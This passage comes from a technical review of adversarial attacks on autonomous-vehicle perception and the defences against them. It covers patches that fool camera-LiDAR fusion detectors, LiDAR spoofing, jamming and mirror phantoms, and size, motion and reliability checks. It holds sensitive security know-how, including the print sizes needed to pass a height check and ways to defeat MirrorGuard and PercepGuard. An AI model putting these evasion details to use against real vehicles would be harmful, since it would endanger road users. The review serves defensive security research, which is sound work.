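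The 100% figure does not apply to adversarial patches. Jakobsen and colleagues report that Liu and Park excluded adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to mislead the software that processes sensor data. LIFE would not detect them because they do not look like a sensor malfunction. An attacker who disturbed the sensors directly would have to change the camera and LiDAR data together, and gradually, to avoid detection. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* suggests that false laser points placed to agree with the camera image might also escape LIFE.

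### Comparing a label with an object's movement

PercepGuard, which Man and colleagues presented in 2023, checks whether the class a detector assigns to an object fits the shape and movement of the object's image box. A pedestrian usually has a tall, narrow box and moves differently from a car. For each frame, PercepGuard feeds the box's position, height and width into a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier frames. The network assigns a class from this sequence alone. If its class differs from the detector's, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

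To test PercepGuard, Man and colleagues altered videos from BDD100K, a collection of real driving recordings, so that YOLOv3 would label a car "person". They simulated one attacker who knew nothing about PercepGuard and another who knew all its details. The second attacker optimised a pattern both to change the label to "person" and to reshape and move the box so that the sequence of boxes also looked like a person's.

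The table shows the results for patches of different sizes in images of 416 × 416 pixels. The third column shows the share of objects that YOLOv3 misclassified, and the last column shows the share of those that PercepGuard detected.

| Attacker | Patch | Misclassified | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know the defence | 20 × 20 pixels | 83.5% | 99.6% |
| Does not know the defence | 60 × 60 pixels | 92.9% | 100% |
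| Knows the defence | 20 × 20 pixels | 73.3% | 98.7% |
| Knows the defence | 40 × 40 pixels | 80.5% | 90.3% |
| Knows the defence | 60 × 60 pixels | 87.6% | 85.7% |

Larger patches helped the informed attacker because they left more room to reshape the box. When Man and colleagues let this attacker change over half of the image, as a powerful projector might, PercepGuard detected only 42% of the attacks. The simulated pattern could also change from frame to frame, as it could on a screen or from a projector. A printed poster cannot change this way, so these tests probably overstate what an informed attacker could achieve with print.

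Adding the vehicle's own speed and its speed relative to the object made the check much harder to evade. If a vehicle is travelling at 40 miles per hour and an object stays the same distance ahead, the object is not a pedestrian, whatever the shape of its box. In simulated driving, PercepGuard used these speeds to detect 99.4% of attacks by an informed attacker with the largest patch. The detection rate fell to 97.9% if the attacker also falsified the relative speed from the LiDAR, to 85.3% if the attacker instead falsified the vehicle's own speed, and to 72.7% if the attacker falsified both.

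The LiDAR contributed only relative speed to this test. PercepGuard measured the height and width of objects in pixels, so it did not check their real size.

Man and colleagues also tested PercepGuard on the road. They fixed a 40-inch screen to the back of one vehicle and followed it in another with a dashboard camera. In other runs they used a projector in the following vehicle. They displayed ordinary pictures of people and stop signs as well as optimised patches, and counted an attack as effective if YOLOv3 gave the wrong label in three consecutive frames. PercepGuard detected 43 of the 45 attacks, including all those with optimised patches. The 4% miss rate is uncertain because there were so few attacks, and the result is consistent with a true rate as high as 15%.

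Both misses involved pictures of people when the vehicles were moving at only 2 miles per hour, a plausible speed for a pedestrian. A size check would not have depended on speed. A 40-inch widescreen display is about 50 centimetres high, so an upright person shown on it could be no taller than that. With the DrivIng figures and a measurement error of 10 centimetres, the score would be

z = (0.50 − 1.66)/√(0.25² + 0.10²) ≈ −4.3

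which is beyond the threshold of 3.3. But Man and colleagues did not collect LiDAR measurements of the screen, so this is a calculation about their experiment and not one of its results.

Motion and size checks could cover some of each other's gaps. A life-size cardboard pedestrian fixed to the back of a truck might pass a height check, but its movement could expose it because it would travel at the speed of the truck. PercepGuard, which checks motion, needs several frames and useful movement, whereas a size check can sometimes reject a label after one scan.

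PercepGuard's 5% false-alarm rate can increase when conditions change. When Man and colleagues trained it on simulated driving and tested it on real recordings, the rate was 17%.

### When the camera corrects the LiDAR

Some systems use the camera to check the LiDAR detector. LCF3D, by Sgaravatti and colleagues, runs one detector on the image and another on the point cloud, then compares their boxes. If a LiDAR detection has no matching camera detection, LCF3D deletes it. If the camera detector finds an object that the LiDAR detector missed, LCF3D searches the corresponding frustum of the point cloud for it. When the two detectors' labels disagree, it uses the camera's.

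Sgaravatti and colleagues chose these rules because a LiDAR detector makes mistakes of its own. It may miss small or distant objects, because few laser points land on them, and it may report objects that aren't there. The researchers set a low confidence threshold for the detector so that it would find more real objects. This also produces more false detections, which the camera can then remove.

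In tests on KITTI and nuScenes, the fusion method LCF3D performed better than LiDAR detectors alone, especially for pedestrians, cyclists, motorcycles and bicycles. It also did better than several other fusion methods when trained on one dataset and tested on the other, which used different sensors. Neither test included attacks.

The same rules could be harmful in an appearance attack. If camouflage made the camera detector miss a car, LCF3D would delete a correct LiDAR detection of it. If a pattern made the camera detector label a car "pedestrian", LCF3D would replace the LiDAR detector's correct label with the wrong one. But always preferring the LiDAR detector would lose the camera's advantage in recognising objects in ordinary driving.

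A LiDAR detector can mislabel a narrow post as a pedestrian even when the laser points on the post are accurate. A size check can use those points without relying on the detector's label, but it still depends on grouping them correctly.

### The missing test of the size check

No published study appears to have tested the size check against printed attacks. Yu and colleagues' test of expected sizes, described earlier, took its measurements from camera images instead of LiDAR. The success rates of the related tests can't be combined into a success rate for the size check, because the tests used different attacks and could fail for different reasons.

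A useful test would need prints of several sizes. An attacker who knows the size check does not have to redesign the pattern, because printing it larger may be enough. With the DrivIng figures, a measurement error of 10 centimetres and a threshold of 3.3, a printed pedestrian passes the height test if it is at least

1.66 − 3.3 × √(0.25² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.77 m

tall. The attacker could therefore replace the 60-centimetre figure in the earlier example with one 80 centimetres tall. The width of the van would still give the figure away unless the attacker cut it out and stood it on the road.

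The same system would also have to drive past large numbers of real children, unusually tall cars and partly hidden objects, with the thresholds unchanged. Otherwise, a developer could reach a high detection rate by rejecting more labels. The test should also use current detectors, since Faster R-CNN dates from 2015 and YOLOv3 from 2018, and a print that fooled either may not fool a newer model.

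## Why a network that fuses both sensors is not a check

Many automated vehicles already combine camera images and LiDAR points in a neural network, but this doesn't replace a separate size check. The network learns to make one estimate from all its data, not to use sound data from one sensor to reject misleading data from the other. Researchers have made such networks miss cars and pedestrians by changing only what the camera records.

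### Where the sensor data meet

Early fusion combines the data before most of the processing. The detector PointAugmenting, for example, attaches image features to each LiDAR point and then searches the enriched points for objects. Feature-level fusion processes the image and the point cloud in separate branches of a network and then merges the features. Many of these networks place both sets of features on a top-down map of the scene and join them cell by cell. *Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) describes feature-level fusion as the main approach in recent research models.

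In late fusion, one detector analyses the image, another analyses the point cloud, and the software combines their finished boxes. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on automated vehicles, give a typical rule for deciding whether two boxes belong to the same object:

IoU(P(b_L), b_C) > τ

Here b_L is the LiDAR detector's 3D box, P projects it into the image, b_C is the camera detector's box, and τ is a threshold. IoU (intersection over union) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. In the earlier examples, the rear of a car 30 metres away covers 60 by 50 pixels. If both boxes are that size but one is 10 pixels to the right of the other, they share 2,500 of 3,500 pixels, and the IoU is 0.71.

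Other systems use the sensors in sequence, which is called a cascade. In the frustum method of Qi and colleagues, the image detector selects a region, and a second network processes only the LiDAR points in that region.

### How an altered image changes the joint estimate

Cheng and colleagues use a simplified network to explain how an attack on the camera spreads. If a₁, a₂ and so on are image features and b₁, b₂ and so on are LiDAR features, each fused feature is a weighted sum:

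c_i = Σ_j w_ij a_j + Σ_k v_ik b_k

Training sets the weights w and v. If a printed pattern changes a₁ by an amount Δ, the fused feature becomes

c_i′ = c_i + w_i1 Δ

Every fused feature that gives a₁ any weight therefore changes, even though all the LiDAR features stay the same.

Suppose a fused feature equals 0.6a + 0.4b, and the network reports a car when it exceeds 0.5. With a = 0.9 from the image and b = 0.8 from the LiDAR, the result is 0.86. If a pattern lowers a to 0.1, the result falls to 0.38 and the network no longer reports the car, even though b is still 0.8.

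The later layers receive only the 0.38. They would receive the same number if a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, which is weak evidence from both sensors. A real network has many fused features and could in principle learn to distinguish these cases. But ordinary training data contains few scenes in which someone has deliberately made the camera image conflict with the LiDAR, so training does little to teach the network the difference.

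### Painted objects on car roofs

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) designed a single object that could hide any car when placed on its roof. They digitally added the object to recorded images and point clouds from KITTI and from XENITH, a larger dataset from North American cities. A program adjusted the object's shape and colours to defeat MMF, a detector that fuses image and LiDAR features. An attack counted as successful if MMF missed a car it had previously detected or reported a new object that did not exist.

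To compare the sensors, the researchers also optimised the object for its effect on only one branch of the network, though it always appeared in the data from both sensors. The table gives the success rates.

| What the program optimised | KITTI | XENITH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random shape and colours) | 7.64% | 9.17% |
| Effect on the LiDAR branch | 10.11% | 15.33% |
| Effect on the image branch | 28.43% | 49.59% |
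| Effect on both branches | 34.68% | 49.76% |

On XENITH, optimising for the LiDAR as well as the image added only 0.17 percentage points. The image branch was clearly the weaker one.

Fusion helped against attacks that used shape alone. On XENITH, these attacks succeeded 32.60% of the time against a detector that used only LiDAR, more than twice the rate against MMF. But an attacker who can choose the shape can usually choose the colours too, and then MMF did worse than the LiDAR detector. On KITTI, the attack success rates for the two detectors were nearly equal, at 34.68% and 33.23%. Adding a camera can therefore create a new weakness, but these results don't show that it always makes a detector easier to fool.

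Success rates also depend on what the attacker knows. An object optimised on one dataset and tested on the other succeeded in only 17% to 18% of cases.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021) digitally placed a plain grey ball on the roofs of cars in KITTI. EPNet, a fusion detector, missed 5.45% of the cars it had detected without the ball. When they kept the ball's shape and optimised only its colours, EPNet missed 48.64%. The LiDAR points were essentially the same in both tests, so the increase came from the colours.

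In a test of a cascade based on the frustum method, changing only the image hid 42.8% of the cars, because the second network never processes the LiDAR points of a car that the image detector has missed. A size check that starts only from camera boxes would also miss any car the image detector missed.

Tu and colleagues' roof object could also make MMF falsely report cars far from the object. The network matches LiDAR points with image features by projecting the points into the image. A point on a wall 60 metres away can land only a few pixels from the edge of an object 10 metres away. Each image feature depends on many surrounding pixels, so the network can match the distant point with features from the object. The delay between the two sensors makes such mismatches more likely.

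The best defence they tried was adversarial training, or training the detector on attacked examples. It reduced the attack's overall success rate on XENITH from 49.76% to 14.97%. Adding layers that smooth the image features reduced it further, to 10.82%, while the detector's average precision on normal data fell only from 84.64% to 83.97%.

With both measures, the rate of missed cars fell from 43.15% to 3.57%, but the rate of false objects fell only from 11.77% to 7.53%. Tu and colleagues think the false objects persist because they come partly from wrong matches between pixels and distant points, which training on attacked examples does not correct. A size check could reject some of these objects, since the LiDAR points at the reported position may lie on a wall or a flat road. Tu and colleagues also warn that adversarial training may not protect against kinds of attack it did not include.

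### Patches that change only the image

A flat print is easier to make than a sculpted object, and it barely affects the LiDAR. Cheng and colleagues tested such prints digitally against six fusion detectors, using nuScenes recordings with the LiDAR data unchanged. To hide one vehicle, they added a patch 1 metre square to its rear. The vehicle's average detection score fell from 0.728 to 0.156, well below the 0.3 they required for a valid detection. The detectors' accuracy on other objects hardly changed.

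The next table covers the five detectors for which they also list LiDAR-only accuracy. Accuracy is mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Detector | Accuracy, LiDAR only | Accuracy, LiDAR and camera | Target's score without patch | Target's score with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.576 | 0.664 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.649 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 0.168 |
| TransFusion | 0.655 | 0.689 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
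| DeepInteraction | 0.692 | 0.699 | 0.658 | 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.609 | 0.654 | 0.894 | 0.189 |

The camera adds less than one percentage point to DeepInteraction's accuracy, but a patch that affects only the camera cuts the target's score by 83%. A sensor's contribution in normal driving is therefore a poor guide to how much damage an attacker can do through it.

Cheng and colleagues also placed a 2 by 2.5 metre patch on the road, 7 metres ahead of a stationary vehicle, to hide everything nearby. BEVFusion-PKU's accuracy fell from 0.824 to 0.353 and BEVFusion-MIT's from 0.886 to 0.553. The other four detectors were almost unaffected.

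They trace the difference to the part of the network that processes the image. Both BEVFusion models use a transformer, which relates distant parts of an image to one another, while the more resistant detectors mostly use networks that concentrate on small neighbourhoods of pixels. When they retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a network that concentrates on small neighbourhoods, the areas most sensitive to an attack were mainly on the objects. This change might prevent a patch on the road from hiding a pedestrian, but a patch on the object worked against all six detectors.

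Cheng and colleagues had advantages that a real attacker might lack. They had full knowledge of each network, and they optimised each patch on the first half of a recording and tested it on the second half. The effect also depended on distance, as a larger road patch cut BEVFusion-PKU's accuracy by 59% at 9 metres but by less than 1% at 10 metres.

They also photographed a printed patch on a real road, with three people standing where pedestrians had stood in a nuScenes scene. The average score for the three fell from 0.672 to 0.217. But the LiDAR data came from the original recording, and no vehicle drove towards the patch.

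The detectors in these tests date from 2022 or earlier, but newer work suggests that the weakness remains. *Agent-OBJ* (November 2026) reports that a single 3D object can degrade both camera-only and camera-LiDAR detectors.

### What a separate check gains and loses

Unlike a fused feature, a width measured from laser ranges alone does not change when a pattern alters the image. If a patch on the back of a car fools the image detector, the car's LiDAR points still form a cluster 1.8 metres wide.

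Giving up fusion to get this protection against printed patterns would make a vehicle worse at everyday detection, especially of motorcycles and bicycles. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Sadeghian, Hooshyaripour and colleagues, 2025) lists nuScenes results for TransFusion with and without a camera. Adding the camera raises average precision from 86.2% to 87.1% for cars, from 68.3% to 73.6% for motorcycles, and from 44.2% to 52.9% for bicycles.

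A better arrangement is to keep the fusion network and run the size check beside it. The network's accuracy stays the same, and the check keeps the LiDAR measurements separate from the image features. This arrangement requires more computing and a rule for what to do when the two results differ, and it produces the false alarms calculated earlier.

Late fusion also needs such a rule. An attack on the camera changes only the camera detector's boxes, but its effect on the final result depends on how much weight the software gives those boxes. Giving more weight to the LiDAR makes the result less vulnerable to camera attacks but more vulnerable to LiDAR errors.

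Tests of Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, illustrate this trade-off. Apollo processes the two sensors' data separately before combining the results. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) simulated each sensor fault in 100 driving scenarios and looked for collisions, traffic offences and other safety violations that happened only with the fault.

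A misaligned camera caused an average of 0.6 violations, a broken lens caused 34.2, and a misaligned LiDAR caused 95. Tests with a real vehicle reproduced over 60% of the violations found in simulation. The tests used sensor faults rather than printed attacks, but they show that processing the sensors separately does not protect against an error in the sensor the system relies on most.

Khan and colleagues criticise the common practice in security research of demonstrating an attack on one sensor and then recommending fusion as the remedy without testing whether it stops that attack. The same criticism applies to the size check, which has not been tested against printed patterns.

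### Making fusion more robust

Supporters of fusion can reply that a network need not trust both sensors equally. Sadeghian and colleagues developed ReliFusion, which estimates the reliability of each sensor's data before combining them. During training, the network learns to give matching image and LiDAR data similar internal descriptions, and to separate them when one is corrupted. It then calculates a confidence score for each sensor:

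C = σ(Wz + b)

Here z is the network's description of that sensor's data, W and b are learned in training, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The network multiplies each sensor's features by that sensor's score, so unreliable data has less influence.

In the earlier example, where the pattern lowered the image feature to 0.1, the fused result was 0.38. If a reliability estimate changed the weights from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.1 for the camera and 0.9 for the LiDAR, the result would be

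0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.73

and the network would report the car again.

This works only if the network detects that the image is unreliable. A camera that has failed or iced over produces obviously abnormal data, but a printed patch can leave the image sharp and normal almost everywhere. The confidence score also depends on features from the attacked image, so an attacker who knows the network could optimise the patch to hide the car and keep the camera's score high. Sadeghian and colleagues designed ReliFusion for sensor malfunctions and tested its robustness by simulating them.

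A single score for a whole camera is also a coarse measure when a pattern covers only a small part of the view. Newer methods work on smaller areas. *RAF* (2026) predicts which parts of the image bad weather has damaged and suppresses the features from those parts. *SARFusion* (2026) selects the camera, the LiDAR or both for each possible object. It also notes that many earlier methods focus on corruptions chosen in advance or on the failure of a whole sensor.

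Such methods can work well for the faults they address. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) describes one that gives less weight to doubtful image features. When sensors failed, its score for identifying objects and surfaces in 3D scenes fell by 1.2 percentage points, compared with about 5 for an earlier method. This is a good reason to use reliability weighting in ordinary driving, but because the failures were accidental, it is weak evidence that the network would resist a pattern someone has optimised against it.

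### When the sensors disagree

A network that compares its sensors can detect a conflict without being able to tell which sensor is wrong. Zhou, Wu and colleagues make this point in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (October 2026). They tested five fusion systems that combine a camera with radar, which measures distance with radio waves.

Blurring or distorting the camera image reduced the accuracy of camera-radar detectors far more than corrupting the radar data did. Strong blur lowered the mean average precision of one detector, CRN, from 0.473 to 0.353. In a separate test, removing 70% of the radar points lowered it only from 0.575 to 0.559. Zhou and colleagues explain that these systems rely mostly on the camera and discard many radar points that don't match what the camera detects. The imbalance may be smaller in camera-LiDAR systems, because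 a LiDAR supplies many more points than a radar.

They suggest measuring disagreement between the camera's distance estimate, d_c, and the radar's, d_r, roughly as

e = |d_c − d_r|/(σ_c + σ_r)

where σ_c and σ_r are the uncertainties of the two estimates. If the camera gives 30 metres with an uncertainty of 2, and the radar gives 10 metres with an uncertainty of 0.5, e is 8. If the two distances are swapped, e is still 8. The formula shows that something is wrong but gives no clue to which estimate to reject.

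For such cases, Zhou and colleagues propose predicting the current scene from earlier frames and checking which sensor's data differs from the prediction. They also suggest keeping separate camera, radar and fused pathways, so the vehicle can switch between them if one sensor becomes unusable. Both are design ideas that they have not tested.

Prediction should help when a camera suddenly blurs or a false image flashes up on a screen. It would help much less with a car painted on the road, because the painting is already there when that stretch of road comes into view, and both sensors' data then change as they would for any fixed part of the scene.

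The size check avoids part of this problem because it concerns only dimensions, which LiDAR measures more reliably than a camera. The software can therefore reject the label without treating the camera as faulty. This holds only if the laser returns are genuine.

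## How the laser measurement can be deceived

A size check measures whatever points the LiDAR supplies, so an attacker can defeat it by adding false points or removing real ones. Researchers have done both by aiming lasers at the sensor and by using ordinary mirrors. Others have designed solid objects that LiDAR detectors miss or misclassify. The laser points on such an object can remain accurate even when it fools the detector, so a size check can still use them.

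### False points from an external laser

A LiDAR receiver cannot identify the source of an infrared flash. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) explains that any light that arrives while the sensor is waiting for an echo looks like a real echo. The sensor then records a point, even if no surface is there. Feeding a LiDAR false signals in this way is called spoofing.

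The number of points that attackers can add has risen quickly. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao, Xiao and colleagues could reliably add about 60 points to the scans of an early sensor. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) cites later experiments that added 140 points in 2020, 4,200 in 2023 and 16,000 in 2025. The 2025 experiment used electromagnetic interference instead of a laser.

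The coarser sensor in the earlier examples records about 44 points from the rear of a car at 50 metres, so even 60 points could imitate a distant car. The EM4 records about 2,840 points from a car at 25 metres, which is fewer than 4,200. However, these experiments used different sensors, so the same equipment might not work against an EM4.

False points copied from a recording of a real car have a real car's width and height. A size check would accept them if the camera detector also reported a car there, perhaps because of a printed or projected picture.

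An attacker who only wants the vehicle to brake may not need to manipulate the camera image. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) in which 1,000 false points arranged as a wall were enough to trigger emergency braking. Software that can detect a camouflaged car by treating unlabelled clusters as obstacles can also brake for a false wall.

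One defence is to look for the object's shadow in the point cloud, as in the earlier example of the painted car. Suppose a box-shaped car 1.5 metres high and 4.5 metres long is 20 metres ahead of a LiDAR mounted 2 metres above the road. The beam that just clears the far end of its roof reaches the road at a distance of

24.5 × 2/(2 − 1.5) = 98 m

Any return from the road directly behind the car, at a shorter distance than this, would show that nothing solid is where the car appears to be. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) introduced CARLO, a defence that looks for such violations of occlusion and free space. Shadow-Catcher, from 2021, examines the shadow region. Both work best against sparse false points, because many beams still reach the road behind them. An attacker who could replace every return from the shadow region might pass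 both tests.

Another approach, used by a program called 3D-TC2, is to compare an object's position with a prediction from earlier scans. A car that suddenly appears 15 metres ahead is therefore suspicious. But a real car can also come into view suddenly from behind a truck, and a false car that lasts for several seconds looks plausible because it is in the earlier scans too.

### Removing points from a moving vehicle's scan

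Newer sensors vary the timing of their pulses at random or give each pulse a recognisable pattern, called a fingerprint. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), manufacturers originally added these features to prevent interference from other LiDARs. The features also make it hard for an attacker to place false points precisely. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) considers such attacks impractical against sensors that have both features.

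Removing points is easier, because the attacker only has to overwhelm the receiver with rapid pulses until it loses the real echoes. Sato and colleagues developed a version of this attack that can work even against sensors with pulse fingerprinting. They also addressed the common objection that earlier laser attacks were demonstrated in controlled settings and showed little about how they would work in traffic. Their equipment detects and tracks the LiDAR on a moving vehicle and aims the laser automatically, which makes attacks at high speed and long distance more realistic.

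The attack does not work on every scan. The equipment must detect the LiDAR's own pulses to know when to fire, and Zhang and colleagues report that its success rate varied with distance. When it did fire, it removed 97% of the points in a sector 10° wide, all of the points in a 20° sector and 90% in a 60° sector.

These sectors are wide compared with most road users. At 20 metres, a 20° sector is about 7 metres across, so the attack could erase a car but could not trim the car's points to the width of a pedestrian. It is therefore poorly suited to making a false label pass a size check, but it seriously threatens the detection of hidden objects. If camouflage makes the camera detector miss a car and a laser removes the car's points, the software has no label or cluster to examine.

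The attack also removes points from the road and buildings in the same sector, so the software can treat a sector with no points as unmeasured and slow down, instead of assuming that the road is clear. This would cause some unnecessary braking on wet roads, which can disappear from a scan without any attack.

An attacker can also fill the scan with random points by overwhelming the receiver. The 2026 study of jamming argues that the resulting cloud is almost pure noise, with too little structure to recover the scene. It therefore uses the full waveform, which records how the strength of the returning light changes over time. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC* instead describes a chip that chooses unpredictable settings for every pulse to recognise its own echoes. The paper argues that this is necessary because adaptive attacks still work against LiDARs that rely on timing fingerprints.

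### How current LiDAR detectors cope

ATLAS is a benchmark for testing LiDAR detectors against false and missing points. Zhang and colleagues built it from 195 drives in the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of driving recordings. They inserted laser points from real cars 15 to 20 metres ahead of the vehicle or deleted points around a real car at the rates Sato and colleagues had measured. Each attack lasted up to 3.2 seconds.

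The table shows four of the nine detectors they tested. Accuracy is mean average precision on unaltered data. The false-car column covers stationary phantoms of 500 to 1,000 points.

| Detector | Accuracy | False cars reported | Real cars missed, 20° sector | Real cars missed, 60° sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint, one scan | 65.7 | 32% | 100% | 77% |
| LoGoNet, one scan and camera | 68.6 | 37% | 100% | 68% |
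| MSF, eight scans | 74.4 | 54% | 99% | 54% |
| PTT, 32 scans | 74.9 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

The more accurate detectors tended to miss fewer cars when an attack removed points, but to report more false ones when an attack added points. Camera input did not prevent the false reports. LoGoNet, which uses a camera as well as LiDAR, reported slightly more false cars than CenterPoint, even though the attack changed only the LiDAR data.

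Zhang and colleagues blame a common training method, in which developers copy an object's points from one recording and paste them into another. This gives the detector more examples but may also teach it to accept artificially inserted objects. Their evidence is indirect. When they added a memory of occupied space to one detector, it missed fewer cars but usually reported more false ones, which suggests that a lack of memory was not the cause.

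Combining scans also gave less protection than one might expect. At the start of an attack, when only one scan had been altered, a version of CenterPoint that combines four scans missed about 47% of the targeted cars. A size check could do better by keeping an object's earlier measurements when its points suddenly disappear.

A false car counted only if the detector's box overlapped the intended one by at least 70%, so the table leaves out false cars detected in slightly different places. Under the same rule, a real car counted as missed if its box fitted poorly, so the table probably overstates the success of the removal attacks.

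ATLAS tests detectors, not size checks. The false cars came from real cars, so if the camera supplied the label "car", a size check would probably accept nearly all of them, including many that the detectors missed.

### Mirrors

A mirror can create false points without any electronics. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) spent about $60 on mirrors and tested them on a Kia Soul running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The LiDAR's beams bounced off the mirrors onto the car and back, so the car's own reflection appeared as a vehicle in its path. Autoware labelled the clearest phantom a car with 74% confidence. The Kia stopped for the phantom when driving itself at 8 kilometres per hour.

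A flat mirror preserves the size of whatever it reflects, so the phantom car it creates in the point cloud has the dimensions of a real one. If the mirror's edge cuts off part of the phantom, the software should treat the size of the visible part as a minimum, so the label "car" still passes. Pulse fingerprints don't expose the phantom, because the reflected light comes from the sensor's own laser.

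Mirrors can also hide an object. With the Kia parked, Yahia and colleagues put a mirror in front of a traffic cone 4 metres away. The cone disappeared from the point cloud, and Autoware marked the space as free, although both the cone and the mirror were there.

They suggest comparing the LiDAR point cloud with a camera image, since a phantom may not appear in the image. But an ordinary mirror also reflects visible light, so a camera near the LiDAR could photograph the same reflected car. A thermal camera worked better in their test because the place where the phantom appeared was no warmer than its surroundings. They warn that hot weather, rain or a dirty lens could make the thermal check less reliable.

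Defences against false laser signals do poorly on the mirror attack. Bouferroum and colleagues re-created several of them from published descriptions and tested them on 191 phantoms from recordings of the attack. CARLO's test detected none when they drew a tight box around each phantom. A motion-based defence called ADoPT also detected none. Shadow-Catcher's test flagged 68.1% of the phantoms, but it also flagged every real vehicle in a comparable simulated sample, so it could not tell phantoms from real vehicles. The original programs might perform somewhat differently, but poor results are unsurprising because objects in a reflected scene block one another just as they do in a real one.

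MirrorGuard, the defence that Bouferroum and colleagues designed for this attack, uses three properties of reflections. Every beam that produces a phantom has to cross the mirror, and the mirror is opaque, so a point that appears behind it cannot be a direct return. The light also reflects off the mirror twice, once on the way out and once on the way back. If the mirror reflects a share ρ of the light, the echo's power falls to

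P′ = ρ²P

where P is the power without the loss at the mirror. A mirror that reflects 80% of the light therefore reduces the echo to 64%. MirrorGuard searches for large flat surfaces with unusually dark objects behind them, confirms the phantom over several scans and deletes its points.

On nine real recordings, MirrorGuard removed 96.31% of the phantom points, and 98.30% of the points it removed belonged to phantoms. An average of fewer than four phantom points remained per scan, too few to look like a car. In the three recordings with the largest mirror, a phantom blocked the vehicle's path in 1 of 85 scans, down from 41.

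Bouferroum and colleagues also tested MirrorGuard in simulated traffic with a second car following the first. Without the defence, the first car stopped for the phantom and the second hit it in all five runs. With MirrorGuard, the first car did not stop and there were no collisions.

An attacker who knew how MirrorGuard works could double the phantom's brightness, which reduced the share of points removed to 89.30% on the real recordings. MirrorGuard also needs the phantom to appear in four scans. In simulation at 35 kilometres per hour, it sometimes appeared in only three, so MirrorGuard missed it. MirrorGuard holds back suspicious points until it has enough evidence, delivering them 0.73 seconds after the scan. A vehicle travelling at 30 kilometres per hour covers about 6 metres in that time.

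The nine recordings came from one sensor at one site, and three members of the team had also worked on the original attack, so an independent test would be useful. MirrorGuard does not cover mirrors that hide objects, and nobody has tested it thoroughly on glass buildings or wet roads, where harmless reflections are common.

### Shapes that fool a detector

The roof objects designed by Tu and colleagues could fool a LiDAR-only detector through their shape alone, but a size check could still use the points on the car beneath. If such an object adds 50 centimetres to a car 1.5 metres high, the total height of 2 metres scores about 1 with the DrivIng figures, so the check would accept the label "car".

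Altering the ground can fool a detector too. Bouferroum and colleagues cite experiments in which mats on the road removed some of the ground returns, and a detector mistook the resulting gap for a car. A size check would find no surface above the road to measure, so it should not confirm the "car" label. However, missing points alone do not prove that the space is empty.

### Keeping the camera and LiDAR in agreement

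An attacker who controls both the camera and LiDAR data could supply a false label and measurements that match it. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies and found that only a few examined attacks on sensor fusion, so there is much less evidence about these attacks than about attacks on a single sensor.

The frustum attack, which Hallyburton and co-authors introduced in 2022, uses a real object to make false laser points seem plausible. The camera detector draws a box around a real car, and the attacker adds false points at a different distance within the frustum behind that box. The points project into the box, so the wrong distance can pass a simple check that the two sensors agree.

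A size check limits how far the attacker can move the car. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 metres high and 20 metres away is 75 pixels tall in the image. If the false points put it at 40 metres, its height should be

H = hZ/f = 75 × 40/1,000 = 3 m

A false cluster only 1.5 metres high would not match the image. A cluster 3 metres high would match, but it would have to be 3.6 metres wide to fill the box, and that width scores more than 5 for a car. Changing the car's measured distance only from 20 to 22 metres would pass, since the calculated height would be 1.65 metres, but it would do less harm. This defence requires the software to compare the cluster's height with the height calculated from the image.

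In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) studied an attack that creates the whole object. They added a picture of a car or pedestrian to the camera image and laser points from a real one to the LiDAR data, at the same position 20 to 40 metres ahead. Across 400 KITTI scenes, the system reported the false object in 85.5% of cases (88% for cars and 83% for pedestrians).

These phantoms would also defeat a size check, because their points came from real objects of the right class. However, Khan and Hasan simulated the effects on the sensors and did not build the equipment. A physical attack would need an infrared projector and a device for adding false laser points, both aimed at a moving vehicle and synchronised to within a fraction of a second. At 30 metres, an aiming error of half a degree would separate the picture from the points by 26 centimetres.

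The experiment also does not show how much the picture contributed. PointPillars, the network that produced the final detections, was originally designed to use LiDAR alone, and Khan and Hasan did not report results for the false laser points without the picture. The 85.5% may mostly reflect how often the network detects a realistic cluster of points. The result is good evidence that sensors can agree on an object that isn't real, but weak evidence about how often a physical attack would succeed.

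Other attacks try to make both sensors' detectors miss a solid object. In 2021, Cao and co-authors designed 3D-printed objects to do this. *Agent-OBJ* describes a newer method that uses a language model to generate objects resembling pedestrians. In simulated nuScenes scenes, a camera detector missed 68% of these objects, a fusion detector missed 96%, and both missed 64%. Both missed only 1% of ordinary generated pedestrians.

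The method keeps each object's dimensions close to those of an average pedestrian, which makes the object less conspicuous but does not remove it from the point cloud. The objects were 5 to 15 metres ahead, where even the coarser sensor should record more than 100 points on a pedestrian. If the camera detector misses the object, there is no label to test, but software that examines unlabelled clusters could still detect the obstacle. The same applies to a printed object large enough to return several points.

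### How much harder the attack becomes

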